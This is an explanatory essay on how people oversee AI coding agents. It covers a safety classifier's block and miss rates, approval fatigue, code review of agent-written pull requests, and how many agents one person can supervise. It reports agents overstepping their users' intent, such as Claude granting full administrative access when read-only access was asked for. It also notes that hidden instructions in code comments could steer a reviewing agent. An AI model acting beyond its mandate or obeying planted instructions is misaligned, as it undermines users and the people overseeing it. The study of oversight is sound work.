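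### One dangerous action in a thousand

A high approval rate can also be correct. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of actions, and users who approve 97% reject too many.

Suppose 100,000 actions need a decision and 100 of them are dangerous. A human reviewer refuses 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as the testers did, and roughly 3% of the safe ones, assuming the reviewer rejects them as often as users reject prompts in practice. The classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the safe ones. Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate in March on 10,000 of its employees' actions.

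| Out of 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous | Person | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 14 | 89 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 86 | 11 |
| Safe actions stopped | about 3,000 | about 400 |
| Share of stopped actions that were dangerous | about 0.5% | about 18% |

Even with the classifier, more than four in five of the blocked actions are safe, because safe actions are so common that a tiny error rate still produces hundreds of false alarms. These false alarms cause little disruption, since Claude receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. The figure of 3,000 for the person probably overstates the number of mistakes, because people also reject safe commands when they would rather do something else.

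The numbers of dangerous actions let through are uncertain too. At the testers' rate, a person who had already answered 50 prompts would stop 5 of the 100 and let 95 through. The classifier's March version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and at that rate it would let 17 through instead of 11. Somebody had noticed each of those 52 cases, so they may leave out subtler ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test of an early version, on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which reportedly found that 81% of the actions it should have stopped went ahead.

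Careful reading could beat all of these figures, but it takes time. Answering 100,000 prompts at five seconds each would take a person about 139 hours. At 30 seconds each, which is not long for an unfamiliar command, it would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to find 100 dangerous actions.

With the classifier, agents don't have to wait for a person's approval, so they will do more. At the rates in the table, they could take nearly eight times as many actions before the classifier let through as many dangerous ones as the person did. A company that used the classifier to run twenty times as many agents would have more accidents than before, even though each action would be safer.

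### What the classifier leaves to people

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic lets Claude read and search files without a check because this changes nothing, and lets it edit files inside the project because people can review and undo those edits later. The classifier handles most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. A quick filter checks each of these actions and errs towards blocking. On its own, it would block 8.5% of safe actions. A slower check then reasons about the actions the filter blocked, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

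The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. At Anthropic, it blocked Claude's attempt to grant full administrative control of an account after someone had asked for read-only access to billing records.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, if a developer tells Claude to "clean up the PR", Claude may overwrite part of the project's history, which the developer never mentioned. People therefore still have to make clear what they are allowing. Vague instructions matter more under this arrangement because there may be no later prompt where the user could notice the misunderstanding.

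The organisation also has to set the classifier's limits. By default, the classifier treats only the repository in which the agent is working as trusted, so the organisation has to list any other storage or services that count as its own. It can also add hard-deny rules, which block an action even if the user asks for it. A default rule of this kind blocks sending code or passwords to an outside service. A developer who still wants to send them has to switch the classifier off or run the command by hand.

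Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it admitted that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command. The payroll company Gusto limits what its agents can reach before the classifier is applied, and says in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that "you're still responsible for what happens."

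The classifier also doesn't check whether the work is any good. It could correctly allow every command in a task that the agent has completely misunderstood.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Misunderstanding is the most common reason developers step in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervene, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% said that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. A person could catch most of these problems in a plan, which may help explain why users reject so many plans.

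Developers in the survey also reported how often they approve seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, without close review. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or other connected services, at 36%.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly any more careful about approving actions. About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of these still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Code reviewers can also get used to approving, but Wu and colleagues point out that they have a finished change to examine and can come back to it, while someone answering a prompt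 has to predict, in the middle of a task, the effects of something that hasn't happened yet.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more of this quick approval than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. Mackworth's observers didn't improve when he urged them to concentrate, and a security course probably wouldn't do more for developers.

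The survey asked about habits, so it can't show how many mistakes people made. Approving a familiar command at a glance may be sensible, and the survey didn't ask which commands developers had already exempted from prompts. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because the person had finished suspiciously fast. Still, the most common safeguard was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, which 63% used. Only 20% kept or audited a record of what their agents had done. If a developer approves a bad command without reading it and nobody keeps a record, the team may have trouble finding out what happened.

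Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of code before and after a change, less often approved four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and they propose that prompts should show which files or systems an action would change. They have not yet tested whether such prompts would improve decisions or only make people more confident in the ones they already make.

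## Reviewing code that agents wrote

A code reviewer has a finished change to examine and can take time over it, unlike someone answering a permission prompt. But code review developed among people who wrote code about as fast as their colleagues could read it, and agents write much faster.

### What code review was for

Formal code inspection dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described a process at IBM in which colleagues prepared, met in assigned roles and went through the code together. In the much lighter modern version, one or two people read a pull request when they have time and comment on particular lines.

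The obvious purpose of code review is to find faults, but reviewers were never very good at it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a Mozilla study in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved code, and a Microsoft study in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. Comments about names or documentation are easier to make because the reviewer often needs to read only the changed lines. To find a fault in the program's behaviour, the reviewer has to work out how the change affects code elsewhere.

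Review also spreads knowledge, keeps the design consistent and shares responsibility. Suppose a programmer adds a way of storing a user's favourite films, and the reviewer remembers that the app already has one. The author learns about the existing code, the app doesn't end up with two designs for the same job, and two people now know how favourites work. If something breaks later, the reviewer shares responsibility with the author. A team can get these benefits even from changes that contain no bugs, so bug counts alone are a poor measure of what review is worth.

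### What changes when the author is an agent

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to code review there. By April 2026, engineers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% were labelled as AI-written. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

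The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while the share a person approved without comment stayed at about half. Meanwhile, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written pull requests still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that people could not keep up with agents' code by reading it line by line.

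The reviewer may also have nobody to ask what the code was meant to do. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads. Many practitioners complained that no person had ever thought through what the code should do. The reviewer has to work out the intention before judging whether the code achieves it. Others said that polished code lowered their guard. These are opinions, but plausible ones, since tidy code with sensible names used to be a fair sign of a careful author.

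Some other purposes of review are changing too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company. Of the 322 who compared their reviewing with the time before AI, 71% said it had shifted towards bigger questions such as design and intent. Half said review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. More agreed than disagreed that authors now discussed designs with them less in advance, so a reviewer may first see a design when the code is already finished. A welcome change was that authors took criticism of their code less personally.

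### Whether reviewers become less careful

Code reviewers could develop their own form of approval fatigue. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in public GitHub projects over about seven months in 2025. They collected 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, and put each person's reviews in chronological order. A review could end in approval, a request for changes or just a comment.

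These reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. A simpler comparison, between the first and second half of each person's reviews, shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers came to approve more often, and 28% less often.

Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer line comments per review, down from 1.01 to 0.79. Yet the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That includes time spent waiting for attention, so it doesn't show that anyone read more slowly.

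#### The controls

Yu and colleagues checked several other possible causes, including a general rise in approval over 2025. When they separated the date from each reviewer's experience, experience accounted for nearly all of the rise. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so later ones were probably not much easier to review.

Reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general. Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, but approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The rise also did not depend on one agent. Among people who reviewed the work of several agents, approval rose by about nine or ten percentage points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin, though these groups were small.

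#### Three explanations

One explanation is justified trust, in which reviewers learn that an agent's code is usually good and approve more of it. Another is workload, in which pull requests pile up, wait longer and eventually get approved. The third is habituation, in which reviewers stop looking closely because nothing went wrong in many earlier reviews.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation for rising approvals. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. This evidence is inconclusive because comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line with the same care but finds fewer faults will also approve more and comment less.

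The control for experience has a similar weakness. In a different set of GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. These developers get better at writing instructions with practice, so the code could improve as the reviewer gains experience, even if the agent stayed the same. The rising approval would then be justified.

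Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Suppose a reviewer approves 28 of their first 100 pull requests and 42 of their last 100. If 2 of the first 28 approved requests and 3 of the later 42 are faulty, the fault rate is the same and the extra approvals did not lower quality. If 10 of the 42 are faulty, the reviewer is letting a larger share of bad code through. The approvals, comments and delays could be identical in both cases.

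The data also end in July 2025, and companies have since replaced the agents involved. If the newer agents are better, reviewers could have more reason to trust them, but could also lose the habit of checking their code.

#### Other measurements of review

Later evidence is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%, in early 2026. This doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues, because people could be reviewing more of these pull requests but reading each one less carefully. Counting the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer also changes whether independent review is more or less common for agents' code than for people's.

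*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects by AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, people were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. On pull requests with no sign of AI, the figure was 46%. Comments fell on both kinds, so reviewer overload may explain more of the decline than habituation to agents, although some pull requests in the second group may contain undetected AI-written code.

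*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of agents' pull requests got no review, but many of these were in different projects from the human pull requests in the study. In projects with both, 28.9% of agents' pull requests and 34.5% of people's got no review. By the paper's counts, about 30% of each kind had at least one human reviewer. The content of the reviews differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work.

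### What developers do when they can't read everything

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers and heavy users of agents, and 12 worked at the same large technology company, so the interviews are better for understanding developers' habits than for estimating how common those habits are.

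Developers felt distant from code they hadn't written. One wanted to make a small change, such as a different font size, and spent quite a while working out where and how. Another compared reading code to reading handwriting, since people read their own much faster than anyone else's. Both the person who asked for an agent's code and the person who reviews it may be seeing it for the first time, whereas a colleague who writes code is already familiar with it when the review starts.

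They also had to review the same work repeatedly. If a developer asks an agent to fix one fault, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer feels obliged to check everything again. Three rounds of corrections can mean four full readings, which gives the developer a reason to let a minor fault go.

The developers coped with four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
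- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to check.

Some of these shortcuts are sensible. A plan is much quicker to read than the code, and people are good at spotting a plan they don't want. But an agent can depart from its plan, and tests only check what somebody thought to test. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest shortcut, because the developer is least likely to notice a mistake there. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit". Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the results agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

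One developer read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would make decisions based on how well they understood it. For prototypes, several developers were happy to leave the decisions to the agent.

### Faults that get past review

If review of agents' code were failing badly, more faults should appear after the merge. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that fixed something an earlier one had broken. In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agan agent's pull request as for a human's, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.4. In most cases the same agent also wrote the fix.

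In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often projects reverted, or undid, a change over 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for people, 14.5% for Devin and 6.1% for Codex. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were not statistically different from the rate for people. Kraishan detected reverts from messages on later changes to the same file, so some of the reverts counted may have undone a different change from the one studied.

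Both studies draw on the same collection of pull requests, but they rank the agents differently. Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five agents and the highest rate of follow-up fixes. Perhaps its faults were small enough to repair, or its users preferred repairing code to removing it. People also choose which tasks to give each agent, so neither rate depends only on quality, and both rates describe agents from 2025.

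In He and colleagues' data from one company, which run to April 2026, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly even as human review decreased. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But each developer's reverts still rose about 1.4-fold because output had grown so much. Their bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold rise in pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. Reverts also don't capture code that works today but will be hard to change next year.

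None of these studies connects faults to how carefully somebody reviewed the code. They therefore can't decide between the three explanations for rising approval.

### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, thinks teams should stop requiring people to review most changes. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), he argues that agents can meet every goal of review faster and more cheaply, and that having agents write code while people review it is a dead end. He presents no new experiment, so his argument depends on existing evidence about each goal.

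#### Finding faults

Monperrus says that people catch surface problems but often miss deep errors in logic, while an agent can compare a change with the full tests and the history of the code without tiring. Much of his evidence concerns agents' ability to write and repair code, a related but different skill from reviewing it.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, directly tested how well agents review code. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, then had agents review the pull requests that had introduced them, without telling the agents that there was a bug. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important comments. An agent using Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

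The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people had found only afterwards. This supports adding an agent more strongly than it supports removing the person. The test doesn't count false alarms. On two large private codebases, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Yang and colleagues conclude that people still need to take part.

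#### Style and security

Monperrus's argument about code style is well supported. Programs have checked formatting for decades. Agents can also check names and documentation, and few reviewers will miss checking style themselves.

He also argues that agents can search for security weaknesses more systematically than a busy person. But he concedes that an agent may overlook the same kinds of weakness that it tends to write, and suggests using models that specialise in security. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or other text in the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this. A person who read a comment asking for approval would be more suspicious.

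#### Spreading knowledge

Agents can write an explanation of every change, which Monperrus considers more reliable than the occasional remark from a busy colleague. An explanation would help anyone who reads it, but a reviewer has to understand the code well enough to make a decision about it, and may remember it better as a result. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace it. He lists the team's shared awareness of its code as another goal of review, but doesn't argue separately that agents can provide it.

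#### Whether human review is worth its cost

Monperrus estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their hours on review, and says that a pull request often waits more than a day. He argues that the benefit no longer justifies the time and delay, because reviewers approve agents' code when it looks right and the tests pass. For this he cites a paper from 2015, before coding agents existed. *Habituation at the Gate* is more relevant, but it shows that reviewers approve more and write less, not that their reviews are worthless. Monperrus also doesn't estimate how much damage the faults that only people catch would do, so he can't show that review is no longer worthwhile.

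#### The exceptions

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and code for which a named person must be legally responsible. People would also step in when a reviewing agent is uncertain or when a change depends on requirements that no agent has been given.

That last exception is hard to apply because an agent can't report that it is missing a requirement it has never heard of. Someone who knows the requirement has to notice that the change needs human review. For example, no agent reading the code could have known that the manufacturer dropped its translated screens because it had no support staff for those languages. Monperrus would answer that such decisions belong in the specification, and ideally they do, but people often discover what they forgot to specify by looking at the result.

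He gives a similar answer about ethics and accountability, which he thinks teams should handle when they set requirements and monitor the released product. Reviewers seem to also want someone to be responsible when code is merged. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). Unclear ownership was a reason to pause review of an AI-written pull request for 29.3% of them, twice the share for human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

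People may be less strict than they think. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Monperrus's practical proposal is narrower than his title suggests, and it is reasonable for routine changes. A team that updates a well-tested library every week probably learns little from having a person approve each update. But teams have to decide which changes are routine before anyone has read them, and a change that looks routine can still contain an error that matters.

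### Remedies and whether they work

Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' pull requests, and having a second person audit long runs of approvals. They also suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside data on later faults. They tested none of these ideas, and there appear to be no published tests of rotation or these audits for agents' code.

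Rotating reviewers might reduce habituation and still let more faults through. A new reviewer hasn't yet got used to approving, but also doesn't know the code as well. When agents wrote the code, its regular reviewer may be the only person who knows it at all.

An audit that flags runs of consecutive approvals needs a threshold that reflects how often the reviewer usually approves. If a reviewer approves 42% of pull requests and each decision is independent, the chance that any given ten in a row are all approvals is about 1 in 6,000, so such a run is worth checking. For a reviewer who approves 90%, the chance is about 35%, so an alarm after ten approvals would go off too often to be useful. Even an unusual run may only mean that the agent's code was better than usual. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using repeated acceptance to decide where to try a remedy, without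 treating it as proof of carelessness.

Audits could still provide the measure of quality that the habituation study lacks. A second reviewer could examine a random sample of pull requests that a colleague had approved, some early on and some later, without knowing which were which. If the later ones contained more missed faults, the colleague's standard had slipped.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests slowing reviewers down, for example by having them name the failure they expect before they see the test results. It reports that added friction changed people's behaviour but made the tools less pleasant to use, and affected some people more than others. Changing behaviour doesn't necessarily improve judgement. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received an AI-written review found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious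 ones, and saved no time.

The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed gave their highest ratings to measures that reduce the reviewer's load, such as giving people time for review and making authors check their work before submitting it. The ratings came from developers who had used the measures, without a count of faults before and after. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

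Some indirect evidence supports keeping changes simple. Complexity led developers to accept more incorrect code in the experiment, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits (separately saved sets of changes) had about six times the odds of needing a fix. Harder tasks probably need both more commits and more fixes, so splitting them up might not remove the faults. It would give the reviewer less to understand at once, but the extra pull requests would lengthen the review queue.

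## How much work one person can supervise

Most ways of making review more careful also make it slower. Someone who spends twice as long on each change reviews half as many, while the agents keep producing at the same speed. Human attention is therefore limited, and an organisation needs to know roughly how much it has before deciding where to use it.

### What Anthropic found among its own staff

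The most detailed figures come from the study of Anthropic's workforce by Wilmers and colleagues. According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, the study used records of agent use, output and calendars, along with surveys and 17 interviews. Agents overtook employees in total hours worked in March 2026, and by August they worked six hours for every employee hour. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one.

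These ratios depend on what counts as an hour. The study covers only interactive sessions that employees started themselves, so agents that start automatically would add to the total. It also counts subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task, so ten subagents running for an hour add ten hours. It excludes waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones. For employees, it assumes a 40-hour week. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible, so many people probably work longer. If employees averaged 60 hours a week, the overall ratio would be four to one.

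*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates that non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. At the study's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, that is about 300,000 words a week, or three novels. Weekly reading time would be 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read all this text, just as a manager doesn't read every email an employee sends. But engineers can't be reading more than a small part of what their agents write, and code usually takes longer to read than prose.

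*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose title quotes an employee, reports that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can do.

Employees responded by doing more meta-work, which is the work of managing agents, such as writing their standing instructions, building monitors and checking their output. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and it was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. Some employees wrote performance reviews of their agents or had one agent check another's work. The shares are rough, because a model classified 2,000 sessions from one-line summaries, and they measure sessions rather than working time. In an April survey that asked employees how AI had changed their daily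 work, a fifth of the answers described a move from doing the work to managing Claudes, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

Meta-work takes attention now, though it can save attention later if a good monitor replaces an hour of reading each day. Meetings also take attention, and they took up 20% more of the median employee's time than a year earlier.

#### Whether the agents' code lasted

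Wilmers and colleagues also compared agents' code with handwritten code that the same person had added to the same folder in the same month. They found no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reverted the two kinds of code. This comparison is fairer than most because it holds the project and the programmer constant. But the programmer chose which code to write by hand and may have kept the hardest parts for themselves. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting the code, and faults may last longer in code that nobody reads.

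At the company He and colleagues studied, engineers made about five times as many commits as in December 2025, so equal revert rates still meant more reverts for each engineer.

The increase in output isn't all due to agents. The company tripled in size in a year, which could have changed people's work in many other ways. To separate the effects, the study followed 192 engineers who had taken up agents and 74 who hadn't. The first group went on to add much more code, but engineers chose when to start using agents, and may have started just as they began a large coding project. The study also warns that adding more code doesn't necessarily mean the code is better.

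### Whether an idle agent matters

Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike an idle employee on a salary, a waiting agent costs very little, because companies usually pay for the text a model reads and writes. The delay matters only if somebody needs the result, so a prototype can wait but a security fix probably shouldn't.

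The 80% figure doesn't prove that people are overloaded. In January 2026, a typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If the user then takes three minutes to read the result and write the next instruction, the agent waits 80% of the time, even though the user is supervising only one agent at a comfortable pace. A manager who treated those three minutes as waste would be asking the user to think less, because the quickest way to keep an agent busy is to reply without reading its results.

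Hochstein is also concerned that agents are bad at showing how urgent their requests are. An engineer at Anthropic compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an argument from automation research more than twenty years ago that an automated teammate can't judge when to interrupt without some idea of what the people around it are doing.

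Some employees at Anthropic have an agent sort the other agents' requests. This probably saves attention, but if the sorting agent ranks an urgent request too low, the employee may not see it in time to prevent harm.

### A limit from robot research

Researchers who study how one operator can control several robots call the number of robots the operator can handle the fan-out. The same formula gives a first estimate for software agents:

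agents per person = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose an agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs a person, and each intervention takes 5 minutes, including the time to remember what the task was. While the first agent works, the person can help four others for 5 minutes each. By then the first agent needs attention again, so the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5.

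If an agent's turn lasts a typical 45 seconds and each intervention also takes 45 seconds, one person can handle only two agents. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes. If every turn lasted 45 minutes and each intervention took 5 minutes, one person could handle ten agents.

But a longer run usually leaves more to check. If the agent works for an hour instead of 20 minutes, and checking the result takes 15 minutes instead of 5, the fan-out is still five. An agent that can work alone for longer helps only if each hour of its work takes less time to check.

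Carelessness also raises the fan-out. Someone who approves everything in five seconds could handle 241 agents that each work for 20 minutes at a time. The result is meaningful only if the intervention time is long enough for the person to find faults.

Even then, the person in the example could handle at most five agents, because the formula assumes that each agent needs help just as the person finishes with another. In practice, three agents may need help within a minute of each other, and then none for 15 minutes.

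### Why delays grow so quickly

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows the effect of this uneven timing. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and one person answers them in order, taking longer over some than others. The average time between a request and the completed answer is:

mean time = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is how many requests the person can answer in an hour, and the arrival rate is how many come in. If someone can answer 12 an hour and 6 arrive, the mean time from arrival to answer is 1 ÷ (12 − 6) of an hour, or 10 minutes. At 9 requests an hour it is 20 minutes. Increasing the requests by 22%, to 11 an hour, triples the mean time to an hour, and at 11.5 it is two hours.

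The delay depends on how much spare time the person has. At 9 requests an hour, they can answer three extra requests an hour to clear a backlog after a busy spell. At 11, they can answer only one extra, so the same backlog lasts three times as long. Quiet spells don't make up for this, because nobody can answer a request before it arrives. If 12 or more arrive each hour, the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing.

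Interruptions to the person's work have a similar effect. Suppose meetings take 10 minutes out of every hour, so the person can answer 10 requests an hour instead of 12. If 9 requests arrive each hour, the mean time to get an answer rises from 20 minutes to an hour.

The simple model overestimates the delay for someone with a fixed number of agents, because an agent waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. The next table corrects for this, using the agents from the fan-out example. On average, they work for 20 minutes and then need 5 minutes of attention, but both times vary at random.

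| Agents | Answers per hour | Mean time until answered | Share of each agent's time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 6 minutes | 23% |
| 5 | 9.6 | 11 minutes | 36% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 30 minutes | 60% |
| 20 | 12.0 | 80 minutes | 80% |

With five agents, the person is still idle for a fifth of the time, though the fan-out formula predicts no idle time. Going from five agents to ten produces only a quarter more answers, and going from ten to twenty adds almost none, because the extra agents wait in the queue.

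The agents in the last row wait 80% of the time, the same share as at Anthropic and for the single agent whose user thinks for three minutes. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to measure how long requests wait before anyone opens them. If people open requests quickly, they are probably spending the time reading and thinking, but if requests wait long unopened, people have too many agents and adding more would only lengthen the wait.

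### What a review is worth

A person who can't check everything has to choose. A review is worth doing when:

chance of a fault × chance of catching it × loss > cost of the review

The loss is the damage from a fault that the reviewer misses. It is smaller if a later test would probably catch the fault, or if the team can easily undo the change. The cost is mainly the reviewer's time. The figures below are invented and assume that an hour of review costs $100.

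| Change | Chance of a fault | Chance of catching it | Loss | Expected saving | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a help page | 10% | 80% | $50 | $4 | $8 (5 minutes) |
| A favourites feature | 10% | 50% | $2,000 | $100 | $67 (40 minutes) |
| A change to the payment system | 2% | 40% | $100,000 | $800 | $100 (1 hour) |

The payment change is the least likely of the three to contain a fault, but reviewing it saves the most money. The help page isn't worth reviewing, even though the reviewer would catch most faults there.

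When reviewers are near full capacity, a review costs more than the table shows, because an hour spent on one change delays every request behind it. A team in that position should compare changes by the saving per minute of attention, which is about $13 for the payment change and $2.50 for the favourites feature.

#### When reviewers catch less

If a tired reviewer catches half as many faults, reviewing the favourites feature saves $50 and costs $67, so it is no longer worthwhile. Reviewing the payment change saves $400, still well above its cost.

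Under a literal reading of the rule, a team with inattentive reviewers should review less. This may be right for minor changes, where an inattentive review wastes time and gives people false confidence, but it would be dangerous for payments. If reviewers caught only 10% of payment faults, each $100 review would still be worthwhile, because it would save $200 on average. But the faults they missed would leave an expected loss of $1,800 per change. The team would also need another safeguard, such as a limit on how much money the new code can move in its first week.

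Detection also depends on how much the person has to review. For example, a reviewer might face 20 changes in a day. Five are risky, with an expected loss of $1,000 each before any review, and the other 15 have an expected loss of $50 each. A reviewer who rushes through all 20 and catches 20% of the faults saves $1,150. One who reads only the five risky changes and catches 60% saves $3,000. The actual improvement in detection is uncertain, but an improvement would fit the evidence from medicine and visual search. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common, as faults would be among risky changes.

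Most teams don't know these numbers, but they can estimate the chance of a fault from their records of similar changes. A rough guess at the loss is often enough, because a payment error may cost thousands of times as much as a spelling mistake. The chance of catching a fault is the hardest to estimate, since reviewers don't know what they missed.

The rule also leaves out what reviewers learn about the code, and it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $100,000. A small company that could survive losing $100,000 might not survive losing $10 million, so it should give very large losses extra weight.

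### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

A team can replace the dollar amounts with a few categories. It might let agents merge changes that are easy to undo, and require a person to approve anything that moves money, deletes data or contacts customers.

Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* makes a general case for this kind of filtering. It draws on Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in complex systems), who argued that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system has ways to behave. Agents produce far more variety than a person can handle one change at a time. The essay recommends condensing what reaches the person and extending the person's influence through rules that every agent follows.

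One of its examples is a developer who used to read 200 logs a day from a testing agent and now relies on a dashboard that sends an alert only if the success rate falls below 98%. This saves a lot of reading, but if each log covers one run, four runs could fail every day without an alert, and all four might involve payments. The developer should group the runs by how much is at stake, calculate a success rate for each group, and set an alert for any failed payment.

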